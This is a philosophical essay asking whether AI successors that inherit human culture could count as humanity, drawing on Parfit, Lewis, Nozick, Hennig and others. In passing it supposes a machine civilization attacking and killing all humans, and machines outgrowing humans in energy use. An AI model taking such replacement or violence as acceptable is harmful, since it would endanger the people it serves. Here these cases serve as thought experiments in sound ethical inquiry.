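In one of Parfit's examples, a club lapses, and its members later start a club with the same name and rules. If the old club had a rule about how members could reconvene it after a gap, that rule could have settled whether this is the same club. Without such a rule, "This is the same club" is neither true nor false, and the question is empty. We can still decide to call it the same club, but that would only be a choice of words.

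Some questions about the identity of clubs are not empty. Two clubs with the same name and rules might meet on the same evening in different towns. If a member of one asks whether you belong to the very same club, she is asking which of two possibilities is true.

The Combined Spectrum is Parfit's main attempt to persuade people that questions about their own identity can be empty too. He imagines a range of operations on himself. In the first, the surgeons do nothing. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with slightly different ones, and the man who wakes up lacks some of Parfit's memories, enjoys acting, and seems to remember a little of the film star Greta Garbo's life. In each later operation they replace more cells, and the result is less like Parfit and more like Garbo in body and mind. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and use new matter to make an exact copy of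 Garbo as she was at thirty.

Parfit survives the first operation and clearly doesn't survive the last. If there is always a yes-or-no answer, there must be two neighbouring operations such that he survives one and dies in the other, although the surgeons replace only a few more cells and break one more psychological connection. Parfit finds it hard to believe that the difference between life and death could be so slight, or that there could be a line nobody could find. Performing the operations wouldn't reveal it. At some point the person who woke up would stop believing that she was Parfit, but people's beliefs about who they are prove nothing in cases like these.

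There could have been evidence for a sharp line between surviving and not surviving. If a soul carried our memories and character, surgeons might have found that they could replace much of someone's brain without affecting his mind at all, and that one further replacement then changed it completely. What we know about the brain suggests instead that psychological connectedness can hold to any degree. Parfit therefore concludes that, in the middle of the range, it is an empty question whether the person who wakes up would be him.

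### A series of futures

We can construct a similar range for humanity from a long series of possible versions of the year 2300, each with ten billion inhabitants who belong to one civilization. (If humans and AI systems formed two civilizations, there would be two candidates for being humanity, which is a further problem.) In the first version, everyone is human. All the links of memory, belief and intention between us and them run through humans, and human engineers are still refilling the Aral Sea.

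Each later future has one human fewer and one artificial inhabitant more. Fewer links run through humans, and a few more have disappeared. Halfway along, five billion humans remain, about half of the civilization's languages, sciences and unfinished projects came from us, and crews of humans and machines run the pumps. Much further on, a hundred million humans live among 9.9 billion machines. They speak a language the machines invented, some sing songs with very old tunes, and nobody knows why anyone wanted to fill the sea. The last future has no humans and no links, and its inhabitants are machines from another planet that have never heard of us.

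The series has to vary both the inhabitants and the links. If machines gradually took our place but inherited everything, someone could say that humanity survived in every future. Someone who thinks of humanity as a species could say the same if the links disappeared but everyone remained human. Nobody can say it about the last future in this series, where the inhabitants are all machines and no links to us remain.

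The argument, which adapts what Parfit says about persons, is as follows:

1. The inhabitants of the first future are humanity.
2. The inhabitants of the last future are not.
3. If the question always has a yes-or-no answer, there are two neighbouring futures such that humanity survives in one and not in the other.
4. No two neighbouring futures differ enough for that.
5. So in some of these futures the question has no yes-or-no answer.
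6. Someone who knew all the facts about the inhabitants and their links would learn nothing more about these futures from being given an answer.
7. So in these futures the question is empty.

The people of the first future are about as far from us as we are from the people of the 1750s, and nobody thinks humanity has ended since then. The machines of the last future come from somewhere other than Earth because Bostrom's definition of humanity would include machines from Earth, which would open the claim about that future to dispute. The third step is only logic. If every future in the series gets a yes or a no, there must be a first no.

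The fourth step is the most open to attack. The most natural place for a line is between the future with one human and the future with none, since on the dictionary definition humanity ends when the last human dies. But it is hard to believe that a civilization of ten billion machines counts as humanity's survival while one old man lives in it and stops counting when he dies. Even this line would not be sharp, because surgeons could gradually replace the old man's body with artificial parts, and there would be no particular moment at which he stopped being human.

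Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we cannot find, so that a single grain makes the difference between a heap and something less. If they are right, there is a line somewhere in the series. But its position would depend on how people happen to use the word "humanity", which gives nobody a reason to prefer the future on one side of it to its neighbour. The same is true if we draw the line ourselves. Parfit says we might decide that ten grains make a heap and nine do not, and we might similarly decide that a civilization is humanity as long as half its members are human. He regards such definitions as harmless, but he thinks it clearly irrational to draw an arbitrary line through the Combined Spectrum and then regard the case on one side as no worse than ordinary survival and its neighbour as no better than death.

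Parfit illustrates the sixth step with the example of a copse. If I know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learn that there is a copse there, I have learned only that we can call such a group of trees a copse. Similarly, suppose that a historian in the middle of the series has complete records of who lived, what they believed, whom they learned it from, and which plans they carried out. If a colleague tells her that this civilization is humanity, she learns of no new birth, belief or plan. If another colleague tells her that it isn't humanity, she has no reason to look for a mistake in the records.

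### Why groups are easier than persons

History contains many borderline cases of nations and clubs, but hardly any of persons. There is also a deeper reason why people resist reductionism about themselves. If a man knows that someone in the middle of the Combined Spectrum will wake up in agony, he wants to know whether *he* will feel it, and it seems that either he will or he won't. This worry doesn't arise for humanity unless humanity is itself conscious, and there is little reason to believe that it is. If ten people break their legs in the middle of our series, ten people will be in pain whether or not their civilization is humanity, and there is no further pain for humanity to feel.

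The word "humanity" can still mislead us. Parfit says we most easily mistake facts about our concepts for facts about reality when the concepts have emotional or moral significance. "Humanity will die out" sounds like a report of a massacre, but it could be true of a future in which nobody died sooner than they otherwise would have. Everyone now alive will be dead by 2300 in every future in the series.

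It seems better to say that humanity and France both exist, and that in some cases there is no answer to whether they still do. Some people instead conclude that there is no such thing as humanity. Parfit discusses philosophers who think we can refer to something only if its criterion of identity gives a definite answer in every conceivable case. They must say that France does not exist.

### Clear cases

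A vague boundary does not make the clear cases doubtful. There is no exact moment when day becomes night, but noon is not night. If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, humanity would be extinct, and puzzling cases in the middle of an imaginary series would not make the question of whether it had survived empty.

Parfit agrees that questions about identity have answers in nearly all actual cases. But he says a question can be empty even when it has an answer, because someone who knew the other facts wouldn't need the answer. If we know that an asteroid killed eight billion people, that no child will ever be born again and that all our projects have stopped, we learn nothing more from being told that humanity is extinct. We usually ask such questions because we don't know the other facts. A patient who asks whether she is about to die wants to know what will happen to her body and mind, not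 whether the word "die" applies.

The objection does show that the series proves less than Parfit believes. The series establishes only that the question has no answer in the middle cases. The claim that the question is also empty at the ends depends on reductionism, which someone might reject while accepting that "humanity" is vague.

Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, offer a related reply about persons, suggesting that personal identity may be a biological reality that holds up across realistic life events. If so, we may not need a theory that also works for science fiction. This is a fair reply for persons, since hardly anyone will ever have an operation like those in the Combined Spectrum. It is weaker for humanity, because if AI systems gradually took over the running of civilization, the real world would pass through something like the middle of that spectrum.

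### Species as individuals

Some biologists and philosophers have held a view of species that seems to give the question a definite answer. People used to think of *Homo sapiens* as a class, like gold, which is anything with the right atomic structure, wherever it is and however it came about. In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), the biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed that a species is instead an individual, a single thing with a proper name and no defining properties. Organisms would be its parts rather than its members, so each of us would be part of *Homo sapiens* roughly as a cell is part of a body. The philosopher David Hull argued in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978) that species must be historical entities, located in space and time, to play their role in evolution. According to TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy*, this view implies that if all humans died next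 year, humans could never arise again.

If humanity is such an individual, it began in Africa a few hundred thousand years ago and will end when its lineage does. Machines are not part of that lineage, so the answer would be no in the last future and in every future without humans.

Brigandt, in *Biological Species*, calls the view that species are individuals the dominant position, at least among biologists, though some philosophers argue that species are kinds whose members share clusters of properties. Quarfood (1999), in *The individuality of species*, thinks that we can regard species as individuals but don't have to, and that the debate has seemed more important than it is.

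Even if the view is true, an individual can have a blurred beginning or end. Evolving Thoughts' *What is an individual* points out that the notion of an individual is less secure than it seems when we think only of vertebrates. Clubs and nations are individuals too, in that they have proper names and particular histories. Ghiselin himself compared species to firms. After a firm merges, changes its business and sells its name, there may be no answer to whether it is still the same firm. Species also change gradually into other species, and no mother ever belonged to a different species from her child.

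If a species is a lineage, machines that inherited all our beliefs and plans would not be *Homo sapiens*, and neither would aliens with bodies just like ours, because neither would descend from us in the right way. But we already knew that the machines would have no human ancestors, and this doesn't settle whether we should use "humanity" only for the biological lineage. Biologists cannot answer that question by studying the lineage more closely.

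Parfit concedes a point that could help those who think the question must have an answer. When something strange happens to an unknown animal, whether it is still the same animal may depend on whether the process is part of the natural development of its kind, and we might not know this even if we had seen every detail. Parfit says that his own cases are different because they involve artificial intervention, and building AI systems looks artificial as well. But suppose astronomers found ten thousand planets on which toolmaking animals had always given way to machines, as regularly as caterpillars turn into butterflies. We might then begin to think of our biological stage as an early phase of our natural development. On Parfit's own account, this discovery could bear on whether the machines were humanity. It would not settle whether to welcome them, since we can have reason to prevent a natural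 process, such as ageing.

### The dispute between Johnston and Parfit

The philosopher Mark Johnston thinks that identity can matter even if it consists in lower-level facts. Parfit had argued that if one fact just consists in certain others, only those others can have rational or moral importance. He thought personal identity just consists in facts about our bodies and minds, so it cannot be what matters. Johnston calls this an *Argument from Below* and replies with an *Argument from Above*. The higher-level fact may matter, and the lower-level facts then matter because they make it up, even if they would otherwise be trivial. A follower of Johnston could say that humanity's survival matters, and that our languages, schools and unfinished canals matter because they are part of that survival.

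Parfit tests the two arguments on people whom brain damage has made permanently unconscious. Their hearts are beating, so they are still alive, and their being alive just consists in the functioning of their organs. Parfit thinks that if we believe their heartbeat does them no good, we should conclude that it does not matter that they are alive. On an Argument from Above, it is good to be alive, so we should hope that their hearts keep beating for as long as possible. Parfit finds this far less plausible, and says that anyone who accepts it is "treating language as more important than reality". Something similar could happen to humanity. If everyone were gone but automatic presses still printed newspapers in Portuguese, and lawyers had once defined humanity so that this counted as its survival, nobody would think that the definition made the presses worth running.

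Johnston also argues that Parfit's reasoning leads to nihilism. If physicalism is true, all facts consist in facts about fundamental particles, and these have no importance in themselves, so nothing would matter. Parfit answers that he had in mind a closer relation between facts, which is partly conceptual. If we understood the concept of a person and knew all about a man's physical and psychological continuity, we could work out the facts about his identity. Knowing how every particle in his body moved would not let us work out everything relevant about him, even if we understood our concepts. Parfit does not claim that the lowest-level facts are always the ones that matter.

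Humanity seems to be related to its members and their links in the closer way, because our historian could use her records and a dictionary to work out, as far as anyone could, whether to call her civilization humanity. Parfit's answer also shows that it would be a misuse of the Argument from Below to consider the links one at a time, find that a single song or recipe hardly matters, and conclude that none of them do. It may matter that people have pursued an inquiry for three thousand years, although no single day of it matters much. Parfit can accept this, since the length of the inquiry is not a fact about what we call things.

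Another of Parfit's examples applies less neatly to humanity. In it, surgeons could graft a paralysed man's head onto the body of his dying twin. Some people think he should refuse because the resulting person would not be him. But if they were convinced that it would be him, they would not mind the new torso, so the torso cannot matter much in itself.

If we became convinced that certain machines would be humanity, some people would stop minding being succeeded by them. Others would still mind that nobody would have a human face or enjoy the taste of bread. Human bodies, unlike the torso, may matter to them for their own sake. Parfit's argument doesn't show that they are wrong, but they will have to defend their concern as one about faces and bread, rather than about whether the machines are humanity.

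*Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival* raises a different objection, that the unimportance of identity does not follow from reductionism. It argues that Parfit's arguments depend on a generous and contentious view about which material things exist, and that this view weakens his conclusion. For groups, a generous view seems fairly harmless. One group contains all the humans who ever live, and a larger group also contains their artificial heirs. Only the smaller group ends with the last human. Since both groups exist on this view, we only have to decide which of them we have been calling humanity, and we may never have meant one rather than the other.

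Such generosity is more troubling with persons. Johnston has argued that there are no *personites*, which would be like people but shorter-lived, because they would have the same moral status as people, which he considers untenable. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk 2022) draws on Johnston's earlier debate with Parfit to argue that a plausible ethical theory can allow for personites. A similar problem arises for humanity only if groups have a moral status of their own.

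### Facts that nobody may know

The historian in the middle of the series is supposed to know everything relevant, but nobody now knows whether AI successors would be conscious. This question differs from the one about the club. Parfit imagines that we know all about the behaviour and nervous system of a creature very unlike us, such as an insect or an extraterrestrial, that wriggles after what looks like an injury. A behaviourist might say that "it is in great pain" and "it is an insentient machine" describe the same state of affairs, but Parfit finds that incredible.

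Each future in the series that contains machines therefore covers at least two possible futures, one in which the machines feel something and one in which they feel nothing. We could know which beliefs they had taken from us, whom they had learned them from and what they were planning, and still not know which future it was. A definition of humanity cannot settle this, because even if the machines qualify under a definition based on culture or the ability to respond to reasons, we still won't know whether they feel anything.

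Parfit contrasts two questions about pain. A patient who asks whether a treatment will be painful does not know what she will feel. A man who always gets seasick crossing the Channel, and wonders whether seasickness counts as pain, knows exactly what he will feel. "Will the successors grieve for the last human?" is like the patient's question. "Could we call it human grief?" would be like the seasick man's question if we knew everything about what the successors would feel.

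Some materialists doubt that consciousness is so different. David Papineau has argued that our concept of consciousness may be too vague to settle whether a being made very differently from us has it. If he is right, there may be no answer to whether some machines are conscious. But that would be a surprising conclusion, and it needs its own argument because it doesn't follow from the fact that humanity is like a club.

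### Law, promises and inheritance

Parfit grants that the law may need answers to questions that are otherwise empty, but these answers would be "mere decisions". We might decide that someone still has the same audio system if the new components cost less than half its original price, or that a person continues to exist as long as surgeons have replaced less than half his body.

Deciding whether a state continues an earlier one can have large effects. In December 1991 Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat at the United Nations, including its Security Council veto, and the other members accepted this. In 1992 the General Assembly refused to let Serbia and Montenegro continue Yugoslavia's membership in the same way, and their state joined as a new member in 2000. Diplomats knew the borders, populations and constitutions in both cases. They had reasons to treat the cases differently, such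 as wanting one government to answer for the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. These reasons helped them decide, but did not reveal a hidden fact about which country had survived.

Suppose that people in 2050 set up a fund "for the benefit of humanity", and that in 2300 its trustees must decide whether artificial inhabitants can draw on it. Machines that write Portuguese poetry but do not eat would have a good claim if the founders wanted to keep that poetry alive, but none if they wanted to feed the hungry. The trustees of two such funds could therefore reach opposite verdicts about the same machines without disagreeing about anything, because each group would be trying to do what its founders wanted. Similarly, if a woman has promised her dying father to do what she can to keep humanity going, what she owes him depends on what the two of them understood by the promise, and he was probably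 thinking of human descendants.

Once a legal line exists, it can matter a great deal which side one is on, just as a day's difference in age can determine whether someone may vote. Parfit can accept this, since a law makes a real difference to what happens. So it also matters who draws the line. Successors who declared themselves to be humanity might claim property that earlier generations had left to their descendants, while human descendants still needed it.

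### What is left to ask

If a woman alive now could question a historian in 2300, asking "Are you humanity?" would tell her little. A machine that had learned everything from us might say yes, and so might one that merely liked the word. She would learn more by asking whether everyone there is conscious and whether their lives are good. If there are no humans left, she could ask whether they chose to have fewer children or were killed, since that matters. She could also ask what the inhabitants believe, remember or are trying to do because of us. Each of these questions has an answer she does not know, except perhaps where the facts about consciousness are indeterminate. Once she knew the answers, whether to call the inhabitants humanity would be an empty question.

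She might still not know how much it matters whether the heirs have human bodies, or whether links to us are worth anything if nobody human holds them. A definition cannot answer these questions about value. Some people say we need not fear replacement because our successors will be humanity, and others say replacement would be extinction because they won't be. Both still have to explain what they think would be kept or lost.

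## Human and AI lineages that exist side by side

In each imagined version of 2300, all the inhabitants belonged to a single civilization. If humans and AI systems formed two civilizations, each could claim to be humanity, but they could not both be right.

Imagine that ten billion humans live on Earth in 2200 much as they do now, and a civilization of machines lives on the moons of Jupiter. The machines learned most of what they know from us. They read our books, argue about our philosophy and continue work that humans began, but they govern themselves and no longer need us.

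### Whether humanity could divide

Parfit's division argument depends on the fact that either half-brain transplant alone would have saved the man. To apply it to humanity, we have to claim that humanity would have kept what matters if only the humans had survived, and also if only the machines had.

The first claim is obviously true, but opponents of replacement deny the second. They will say that humanity hasn't divided. It is still on Earth and has made something remarkable near Jupiter, just as a woman goes on living after she has a child. The division argument therefore can't show that AI successors preserve what matters about humanity. It can only help people who already believe this decide how to regard a future in which humans survive too.

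We can avoid the disputed claim by imagining a split between two groups of humans. Half of humanity settles on a planet of a distant star, and the two halves lose contact. If either group had died out, humanity would have survived through the other. Instead both groups thrive, and nobody would think this as bad as extinction. So far Parfit's reasoning works as well for humanity as for the man. But his argument also requires that identity be lost in the split, and here it is more natural to say that humanity now lives on two planets.

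### One humanity in two places

Parfit thought it distorted the concept of a person to say that the man who divides survives as a pair of people. Groups are different because their parts are often scattered. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland, its people lived for thousands of years without contact with anyone else, yet we still think of humanity as having been one group throughout that time.

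We could similarly say that the humans on Earth and the machines near Jupiter together make up humanity. Humanity would then have kept its identity through the split, so the split would no longer be an example for the division argument.

This escape needs an account of what holds the two parts together, and a shared past cannot be enough. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a single population of apes that lived six or seven million years ago. If a shared past were enough, that population would still exist, with humans and chimpanzees as its parts. We count the Tasmanians as part of one humanity partly because they were the same kind of creature as everyone else, which machines are not. Humans and machines would have to be united by something like trade, conversation and a sense of belonging together, and these can lapse. If the two civilizations drifted apart until they could no longer understand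 each other, they would no longer be parts of one thing, and the escape would only have postponed the division.

War poses a worse difficulty. Parfit's question about the duel, whether the death would be a murder or a suicide, sounds less strange when asked about groups, since a nation can fight a civil war. But suppose the machines attack the humans and kill them all. If humanity consisted of both civilizations, it has lost one part and survived, as a country can survive losing a province. Someone who had feared for humanity could accept this definition, agree that humanity has survived, and still think that nearly everything she cared about is gone. Defining humanity this way preserves its identity but makes that identity matter even less.

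### Two humanities with a shared past

David Lewis, who described Methuselah, wanted to keep both Parfit's view that Relation R is what matters and the common-sense view that identity is what matters. He proposed that two people existed before the man's operation and shared all their stages up to that point, as two numbered roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. We count only one man beforehand because nothing has yet distinguished the two.

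If this is right, and if the machine civilization will exist in 2200, there are two humanities now. Both include our whole past, such as the building of the pyramids, but one also includes the later humans on Earth and the other includes the machines near Jupiter. Neither will end when they separate.

Parfit compared Lewis's view to the claim that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. Before the operation that divides him, the man is just like any other single person, and Lewis counts him as two only because of what will happen later. Likewise, on Lewis's view, the number of humanities that exist today could depend on whether engineers succeed in building AI successors in the next century.

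Parfit also had a more serious objection. Suppose that one of the two people, Short, dies soon after the operation, and that the other, Long, lives for many years. Short's mental states before the operation stand in Relation R to Long's later ones. So Short has what matters in survival if that is Relation R, but not if it is identity, because the later years belong to Long. Lewis cannot say that both matter, because in this case Short has one without the other.

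Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answered that before the operation Short and Long share a single mind. It cannot want one thing on Short's behalf and something else on Long's, because any thought it has belongs to both. The desire to survive must therefore be a plural one, and Lewis distinguishes two versions of it:

- the weak desire: let at least one of us survive;
- the strong desire: let all of us survive.

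Short's death frustrates the strong desire but leaves the weak one satisfied. Lewis thinks the weak desire is the one that counts, because Long clearly has what matters to him and had exactly the same desires as Short.

This answer is more plausible for the man than for humanity. The man has no reason to favour the person who will wake up in one bed over the person who will wake up in the other. But people alive now can easily tell the two lineages apart, and many would want the human one to last. Lewis could reply that this is only a preference about which branch does better, not a desire for one's own survival. That may be true, but most hopes for humanity are like this, since the people who have them don't expect to live to see the outcome.

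### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick's *closest continuer theory*, proposed in 1981, says that a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it continues the earlier one closely enough and more closely than anything else does. Continuing something requires a causal link to it, not just resemblance. Nozick's main illustration is a group, and Harold Noonan retells the example in *Personal Identity* (2003).

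The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna between the wars, until the Nazis drove them out. Nozick imagines that it had twenty members, three of whom reached Istanbul and kept meeting there. In 1943 they hear that all the others are dead and declare that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine other members had reached the United States and had been meeting there all along. The three happily admit that the American group is the Vienna Circle and that they are only its Istanbul offshoot.

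The real Circle had no such clear continuer. According to the University of Vienna's *The “Vienna Circle” („Wiener Kreis“)*, 13 of the Circle's 20 core members emigrated between 1931 and the start of the Second World War. The group broke up, but most of its members survived and its ideas spread more widely than before.

Under Nozick's theory, the humans on Earth are probably humanity's closest continuer while both civilizations exist, so they are humanity and the machines are an offshoot. If the humans had all died, the machines might have been humanity's closest continuer, and therefore humanity. This would explain why someone could accept AI successors as humanity's heirs if we were gone, but refuse to call them humanity while we are here.

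The theory needs a way to measure closeness, however. Nozick allowed that what a person cares about can help determine which continuer is closest to him, but people alive now care about different things. If we give most weight to bodies and family life, the closest continuer will be the humans, though it may be the machines if we give most weight to science and the machines have kept up our inquiries while the humans have lost interest.

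Noonan's objection is different. Whether there are survivors in America makes no difference to what the three men in Istanbul do, say or remember, but on Nozick's theory it determines whether their group began in Vienna or is a new one that came into existence later. Noonan thinks that each continuing line is the history of something that existed from the start, and that the men in Istanbul were simply wrong about which group had the better claim to a title. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends Nozick against the suspicion that his theory turns "person" into a merely practical notion. Slors thinks it is a theory about what persons are, in which their identity depends partly on external facts.

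It may not matter for our question who is right. Suppose the machines near Jupiter hear that a plague has killed everyone on Earth, and declare that they are now humanity. A year later they get a message from survivors and withdraw the claim. Their memories, books and plans are the same as the day before. If their existence preserved anything of value while they thought we were dead, it still does.

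If two continuers are equally close, Nozick's theory implies that the original no longer exists. The man who faces division could therefore ensure his own survival by paying someone to kill one of the two people who would otherwise wake up. Nozick thought it would be unreasonable to pay a lot for this. He explained that we specially care about the best available realization of ourselves, and that each of the tied continuers is one. Noonan replies that this merely restates the attitude it was supposed to explain. But the attitude is reasonable, and in the case of humanity it is hard to imagine having any other. If the humans and the machines were equally close continuers of us, nobody should destroy one happy civilization so that the other could count as humanity.

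### When a species splits

The German entomologist Willi Hennig, who founded the school of classification now called cladistics, held that a species always ceases to exist when it splits and that each branch is a new species, even if one branch has not changed. Some biologists follow this rule. Suppose a storm carries a few finches to an island, where their descendants become a separate species. The finches on the mainland may number millions and look just as they always did, but on Hennig's rule they too belong to a new species.

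Many biologists think this absurd and say the ancestral species continues as the branch that has changed less, which is close to Nozick's view. Defenders of the rule can answer that which branch changed less is often a matter of opinion, while the branching is a fact. If every stretch of the tree between two forks is one species, nobody has to decide which branch continues the ancestral species.

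Hennig's rule doesn't literally apply to machines, since they are not a branch of any biological species, but we could adopt a similar rule for civilizations. Humanity would then end when the machines became a separate civilization, even if nobody on Earth noticed any difference. It would be foolish to mind this. A conservationist who accepted Hennig's rule and wanted to save the mainland finches still would not shoot the island finches to keep the original species from ending. If we accept the rule for civilizations, a group can lose its identity without losing anything that matters. This supports Parfit's conclusion without assuming anything about the value of AI successors, but only for people who accept the rule.

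### Successors that a description cannot tell apart

Nozick's rule selects one branch over the others when possible, while Hennig's never does. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, asks what can be determined from a description of the branches before anyone adopts a rule.

Shkrob represents a system's history as a series of states connected by changes. For an AI system, the changes might be further training, copying or shutting down. Each state has a list of features that might carry on, such as honesty or a permission to act for someone. For each change, a relation links earlier features to their later descendants. He calls a feature "dead" if it has no descendants, "preserved" if it has exactly one and "diluted" if it has several, though "diluted" does not mean that the feature has become weaker. To find the descendants after many changes, we follow the links one change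 at a time. A feature that has no descendants at some stage can have none later.

Deciding whether a descendant should count as the heir requires a further rule. Shkrob calls a rule *structural* if it depends only on the states, the changes and the links, and not on their names. Suppose we can exchange two descendants of the same feature, along with anything that depends on them, without changing the description. Shkrob proves that every structural rule must then accept both or reject both, because it gives the same verdict whenever the description is the same.

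Shkrob gives an example from algebra. We cannot factor x² + 1 using only real numbers, but with complex numbers it splits into (x − i) and (x + i), where i is a square root of −1. The other square root is −i, and if we swap i and −i everywhere, every algebraic fact stays true. Mathematicians call one of the roots i, but nothing in the algebraic structure makes that root the heir rather than the other.

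He also describes an agent that holds authority on someone's behalf and is then replaced by two copies. Both can be as honest as the original, but only one can exercise the authority. If the description treats the copies alike, no structural rule can say which of them should have it. Shkrob mentions three ways out:

- We can describe the copies in more detail, so that they differ.
- We can bring in a rule from outside the description, such as giving the authority to the copy that a launch record names.
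- We can change the question, for instance by considering only one candidate.

Shkrob warns that a more detailed description can distinguish the copies without justifying a preference for either. Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2019) has an example of this, although he uses it for another purpose. Before anyone knew about genes, if a woman had had two lovers, being her child's father might have seemed to be nothing more than taking on the role. DNA can now distinguish the men. Many people think this settles who the father is, but others think what matters is who brought up the child. Kent suggests that science might similarly discover a fact that makes one of several identical copies a person's only true successor. Even then, we would still have to ask whether that fact was important.

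Shkrob's result does not apply to the humans on Earth and the machines near Jupiter if we describe them in any detail. Humans have bodies and children, and the machines have neither, so swapping the two civilizations would change the description. A structural rule could therefore favour the humans, the machines or neither. The result doesn't determine which of these rules we should adopt. Humans and machines are different, but that alone doesn't show that the difference matters.

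Suppose someone thinks that humanity's continuity consists only in links of memory, belief and intention, and that the human and AI civilizations have inherited equally many such links in the same pattern. He cannot justify preferring the humans on those grounds alone. He would have to add something about bodies or ancestry and explain why it matters. In practice the patterns would differ, since people and machines learn in different ways.

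Shkrob's result applies best to two machine civilizations whose founders were exact copies, and only if their later histories also match. If a meteorite struck one and not the other, a detailed description would distinguish them, but nobody would think the meteorite had made either a better heir. Shkrob notes that his symmetry is an exact version of the ties that cause trouble for theories like Nozick's.

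### The Branch-Line Case

In a later part of the teletransporter story in *Reasons and Persons*, a new scanner records Parfit's body and brain without destroying them, so he walks out of the cubicle on Earth while his Replica wakes up on Mars. An attendant then tells him that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within a few days. He talks to his Replica over an intercom. The Replica promises to love Parfit's wife, look after his children and finish his book, which consoles Parfit a little.

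Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case because his own life continues only on a short branch, while his Replica's life continues on the main line. He argues that his prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people think it is almost as bad as ordinary death.

Parfit supports this with a real example. Some sleeping pills make people forget the last part of the evening, so someone who has taken one may stay awake for half an hour that he will never remember. If he solves a problem in that time, he has to leave himself a note, as he would for somebody else. Parfit had taken such pills, and once found a letter to himself under his razor. During the forgotten half hour he was on a branch line that would end when he fell asleep, and he did not regard this as anything like dying.

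The example shows that we do not mind being on a branch line when we expect to wake up the next morning. We might mind if we expected someone else to wake up instead. Parfit can say that this expectation rests on a belief in the further fact, but the pill example does not support that claim, because the same brain and body continue through the night.

Lewis discusses a similar case, taken from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis thinks that if this insurance would more or less satisfy you, your desire to survive is mainly the weak one. Even then, you have reason to look both ways before crossing the road, because the recording lacks everything since it was made.

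As a parallel for humanity, suppose that people on Earth freely choose to have fewer children after the year 2200, so that each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. The population would take about 34 generations, or some 950 years, to fall from ten billion to ten thousand. Eventually the last human dies. Meanwhile the machines near Jupiter flourish and keep much of what they learned from us.

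The coexistence of human and AI lineages is in one respect better than the Branch-Line Case. Parfit's Replica can learn about Parfit's last days only by being told, which is a poor substitute for remembering them. But each human generation has always learned from earlier ones by being told, so whatever the last humans discover, write or begin can reach the machines in much the same way as earlier discoveries reached us. Also, unless humanity is itself conscious, nobody is in the position of the original Parfit on Earth, who will soon lose consciousness for ever.

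In other respects it is worse. The Replica has all of Parfit's memories, intentions and traits up to the scan, but the machines have inherited only some of what humans pass on to their children. Parfit's branch lasts a few days, while humanity's lasts a thousand years, and the machines might not care to keep the many new songs, friendships and ways of life of those years. Leaving aside what the last humans would lose, this future seems clearly better than one in which humans dwindle and leave no heirs. It would be about as good as ordinary survival only if the machines inherited roughly as much as human descendants would have, and if it made little difference whether our heirs were human. Parfit's case gives us no reason to believe either.

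The slow decline is also a problem for people who think that humanity's identity is what matters and that its closest continuer is humanity. If the humans had all died in 2200, the machines would have been humanity. If the humans linger for a thousand years, the machines either become humanity when the last human dies or never do. If they do, something enormously important changes near Jupiter at a moment when nothing happens there. If they don't, a plague in 2200 would have saved humanity from the extinction that a long and peaceful decline brings about. Both are hard to believe if identity is what matters. If it isn't, we can say that the thousand years of human life were an addition, and that how much of us the machines preserve depends on what they inherited.

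### Branches that compete

Parfit said that the man who divides keeps what matters twice over, which leaves open whether this is worth twice as much. Kent asks whether creating the same conscious life on many computers would be many times as valuable as creating it once, or only about as valuable. If copies add little, a machine civilization that repeated everything humans did would be worth having mainly as insurance. It would add more if it did new things, but it would then be less like us.

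Parfit's two people could live apart and hardly get in each other's way, but two civilizations might both need the same land, energy and materials, and one might come to control the other. Suppose the machines start out using a hundredth as much energy as the humans and double their use every twenty years, while human use stays the same. They will overtake the humans in about 130 years, even if no one intends it.

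This is consistent with Parfit's claim that uniqueness matters little in itself. When the machines take our energy, the harm comes from what they do, not from there being two candidates for being humanity. But it limits what we can conclude from the division argument. Nozick's man would have been unreasonable to pay to get rid of a rival continuer who did him no harm, but it may be reasonable for humans to pay a great deal to prevent a second civilization from arising, or to pay for a treaty that limits its power.

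Much depends on what people want when they want humanity to survive. Suppose humans on their own would have a 90% chance of lasting the next thousand years. A machine civilization would also have a 90% chance, but its existence would reduce the humans' chance to 70%. This example uses invented figures and treats the two risks as independent.

| What someone wants | Without the machines | With the machines |
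|---|---|---|
| That at least one of the civilizations lasts | 90% | 97% |
| That the humans last | 90% | 70% |
| That both last | Impossible | 63% |

Someone with Lewis's weak desire should welcome the machines, and someone who wants the humans to last should not.

The risks to the two lineages may not be independent. Shkrob measures how fragile a branching lineage is by the smallest number of failures that would cut off every branch. If the machines depended on a single archive on Earth for everything they knew about humans, one fire could destroy much of what they shared with us. Competition would also link the risks, since a war could destroy both civilizations. If such a war were likely enough, even someone who only wanted at least one of them to last should prefer that the machines had never left Earth.

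## Whether continuity makes replacement matter less

If the earlier steps of the argument are right, replacement by AI successors closely connected to us would preserve something that extinction without successors would destroy. But the end of humanity could be bad in several ways, and successors who continued our culture might prevent only some of the harm.

### Three losses

If humanity ended, the people alive at the time might die. Their projects and culture, much of it inherited, might come to nothing. The future might also lose value, because it would lack happy lives and great discoveries that would otherwise have existed.

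Philosophers disagree about which of these losses count. In an abstract quoted in the blog post *Extinction* (2023), Finneron-Burns lists four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them. As a contractualist, she asks whether anyone could reasonably object to principles that permit an act, and she counts only the last two reasons, the harms to existing people. On her view, well-connected successors could make extinction less wrong only by making it less painful or distressing for the people who live through it.

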